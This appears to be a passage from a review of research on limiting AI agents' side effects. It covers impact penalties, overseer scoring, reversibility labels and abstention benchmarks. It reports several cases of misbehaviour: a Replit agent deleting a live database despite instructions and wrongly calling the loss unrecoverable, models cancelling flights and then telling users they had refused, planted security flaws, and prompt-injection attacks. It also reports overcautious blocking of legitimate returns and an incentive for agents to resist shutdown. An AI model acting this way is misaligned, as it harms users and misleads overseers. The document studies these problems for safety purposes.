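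The stepwise baseline also removes the agent's incentive to undo things it should undo, such as by closing the front door after going out for groceries. If the wind will knock over a vase while the door is open, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Krakovna and others later proposed returning to the baseline of doing nothing throughout, and rewarding the agent for as long as its task remained done. The agent would then close the door but not put the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear end, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

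Chaotic surroundings are also still a problem, because even ordinary movements have large effects there. Lindner and colleagues think sensitivity to rare actions, such as firing a weapon, matters less, because an agent can avoid those actions and still do its work.

### Overseers in place of goals

A language model that edits software has no short list of states, and nobody can calculate how well it could achieve thousands of other goals. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore keeps the structure of Turner's penalty but replaces the goals with overseers. An overseer can be anything that scores an action, such as a smaller language model looking for security flaws. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for a proposed action and for a cautious alternative.

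They also made the penalty's weight adjust itself. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of bad outcomes, and after each action the weight changes:

new weight = old weight + step × (loss − target rate)

The loss is 1 if the outcome is bad and 0 if it is fine. With a step of 0.3 and a target of 5%, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen good outcomes cancel one bad one, so the weight stays level when one outcome in 20 is bad. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes won't exceed the target if the cautious alternative is always safe and a large enough weight always makes the agent choose it.

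The main test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite collection. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the experimenters secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored each repair after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. The cautious alternative was the repair made with the least effort.

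| Rule for choosing a repair | Repairs with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates came out close to their targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Suppose someone instead picked the most thorough repair for a random 9% of problems and the least thorough for the rest. About 5% of the chosen repairs would contain a flaw (0.09 × 55%), and about 13.5% of the problems would be solved, compared with 14.3% under the overseers, a difference of two or three problems in 300. One possible reason is that the penalty ignores direction, so it penalizes a repair that the overseers rate much higher than the cautious one as heavily as one they rate much lower.

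The second test used text adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, which records when a player lies, steals or hurts someone. In ten runs of one game, an unrestrained agent chose avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was almost unchanged at 55.5, but with a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2% and the reward dropped to 39.5. Another copy of the agent's language model counted the violations during play, so these rates depend on how it classified the choices.

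A long-run guarantee is also of limited use for catastrophes, because the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable for a software flaw that somebody can repair, but not for a missile launch. Overman and Bayati say their method isn't well suited to very rare disasters. Their method also differs somewhat from Turner's idea, because the overseers can score anything they like, and the penalty doesn't have to reflect what people can still do afterwards.

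### A short command and half a million lines

A software agent can have a large impact through a physically small action. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, described on X how an agent made by Replit had wiped his live database with a short command, after he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies.

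The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The loss was much less serious than it first appeared because a way to restore the data already existed. Running the same command on a test copy would have mattered even less, much as turning a key in a missile crew's training console matters less than turning one in a real console. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

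By contrast, the July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines, several hundred thousand times as many as Lemkin's command. It was meant to leave Bun's behaviour unchanged. If such a port succeeds completely, users may not notice it, and developers who keep the old code can return to it.

But a change that large can still miss its aim, because it has many places for mistakes. If only one line in 10,000 introduced a fault, there would be over 50. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) examined the histories of two large programs, Mozilla and Eclipse, and found that larger changes were more likely to need a later correction. So a reviewer who knows nothing else about two changes has good reason to spend longer on the larger one.

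The size of a software change is a better guide to defects when it is measured relative to the code around it. *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005) examined Windows Server 2003 and found that the absolute amount of changed code was a poor predictor of how many defects a component had for its size. Relative measures, such as the amount of changed code divided by the component's size, were good predictors and could separate fault-prone components from the others with 89% accuracy. Neither study measured how much harm the defects did. A hundred misaligned buttons would count as a hundred defects, while Lemkin's database could be deleted without anyone adding faulty code.

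### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

An approval system that judged actions by their length would stop the port and allow the deletion. Several projects in 2026 instead sort an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated customer-service agents. They recorded by hand how each tool that changes something relates to a possible remedy, and scored each relation.

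| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another action reverses it exactly | The author's confidence in the label, up to 1 |
| An action reverses it while some condition holds | The same, or 0 if the condition fails |
| Another action partly makes up for it | Confidence × (1 − the share lost) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Before the agent acts, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. In a hypothetical example, the author is 95% confident that a refund would make up for a purchase, except for a fee that counts as a 20% loss. The score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the program blocks the purchase.

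Kang and colleagues tested this with six language models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks from τ²-bench, where another language model plays the customer. They attempted 150 runs for each model on each type of task. The block improved average task scores in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of the four weakest models, including Qwen3-8B's from 0.351 to 0.462, but lowered those of the two strongest. It did badly in retail, where gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The actions it blocked most often there were returns and exchanges, which customers often have good reason to want.

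The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In one version, the program could use only exact reversals, and the airline tools had none, so it blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. Blocking nearly every change could raise scores if the weaker models were making many changes they shouldn't have made, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

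### How often would an agent have to ask?

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) offer a more general set of five labels for actions, and they do count the interruptions.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then tell someone |
| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
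| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it or make up for it | Never act alone |

Sending a message to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may already have read it. The labels cover 536 tools, of which 333 are R0 and 115 are R4. Anything the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

To test the labels, they went through 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated tasks and noted where their system would have paused for approval. Some runs contained an attack, meaning instructions that an outsider had hidden in material the agent read. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. Their system would have paused before that action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule, which asks for approval before any action that changes something, would have done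 so in 18.

All 11 extra cases depend on treating the reading of a web page as a possible leak. This is reasonable, since an agent can include private information in the address it requests. But treating web pages as ordinary reading brought the score back to 18, so the result reflects noticing hidden ways to send information more than grading how reversible an action is.

In 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, compared with 1,895 times for the simpler rule. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 (about 15%) would have finished without a request. Not all of these requests were false alarms, since people may want to approve a payment even when it is correct. But someone who receives so many requests may start approving them without reading them. A rule that asked only about the most severe actions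 would have made 1,087 requests and caught nine of the 29 attacks.

These figures depend on labels that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with help from AI. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. Waghmare and Sufi don't present this review as independent agreement. Their program passed all 738 checks of its rules, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so this shows only that the program follows those rules.

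### When undoing destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the remedies on specially made files and databases. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's change, so the colleague's paragraph was kept. When both had edited the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

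A database test gave a similar result. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to exactly its original state, so the recovery was perfect by a measure of distance from that state, even though it destroyed the new row. The landowner who floods the marsh again after people have built houses there makes the same mistake. A good test of reversibility therefore has to check that the remedy removes the original change and preserves what other people have done since.

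Whether an action is reversible can also depend on details that its name doesn't reveal. In one test, closing and reopening a browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In a box that allowed formatting, the text was lost in all three. The browsers were controlled by different methods, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Still, a single reversibility label for "close tab" would be wrong in some of these cases.

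### Teaching agents what their tools do

A label helps only if the agent or a separate program acts on it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models in a simulated office where every tool has one of four effects: it computes something, reads information, makes a correctable change, or makes a "destructive" change that nobody can take back. Sending an email counts as destructive, although it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipient will have read it. Agents must propose a destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it.

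The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. The table compares the original model with a version trained on examples of good behaviour, none of which came from the online shop.

| Simulated test | Tasks | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar office tasks | 498 | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Office with new tasks and distracting tools | 775 | 51.7% | 81.5% |
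| Online shop with new tools | 547 | 74.4% | 82.6% |

In the office, the original model took 94 destructive actions without confirmation, while an early trained version took none. In the shop, training increased the number of unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds from 7 to 24, even though the model completed more tasks. In one group of 28 purchases, the trained versions paid without asking 13 to 19 times, depending on the version.

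Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to ask before using tools with particular names, because the descriptions it saw during training didn't include the tools' effects. When they added the effects to the descriptions and renamed some of the tools, unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Another version, trained on extra examples of declining a request when no available tool was suitable, became better at declining such requests but took 64 unconfirmed actions in the shop.

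The most careful trained version took only five, fewer than the original model, but its success rate in the shop fell to 67.1%. These models didn't reliably apply the rule about destructive actions to tools they hadn't seen, even though the rule is the same in an office and a shop. A separate program that checks the labels before each action wouldn't depend on what the model had learned, but the labels would still have to be right.

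### Acting first and refusing afterwards

Larger models also have trouble recognising when they shouldn't act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair are nearly identical, but one contains a reason not to go ahead, such as contradictory instructions or a missing tool. A model gets credit for a pair only if it declines or asks a question on that task and acts on the other. Always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random whether to act can't score above 25%.

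The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They failed about 19% of the tasks where acting was right, but some of those failures had causes other than needless refusal. Each model attempted each task only once. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later models may do better.

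The models weren't more careful when an action would change something. They refused or asked a question in 63% of their answers on tasks that involved changes and 62% on tasks that only asked for information. On tasks where the reason to stop emerged partway through, 74% of the failures came after the model had already received that reason from a tool, so missing information doesn't explain most of them.

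The model acted and then told the user it had refused in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where it should have held back. Of these, 98 were on tasks that involved changing something. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten such runs. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveller with no flight. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

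A traveller who read only the model's final message could believe that the original booking still existed. Liu and colleagues detected the 98 cases by comparing each message with a record of the model's actions. Such a record can reveal a false refusal but can't restore the booking, so a check on irreversible actions has to happen before the model takes them.
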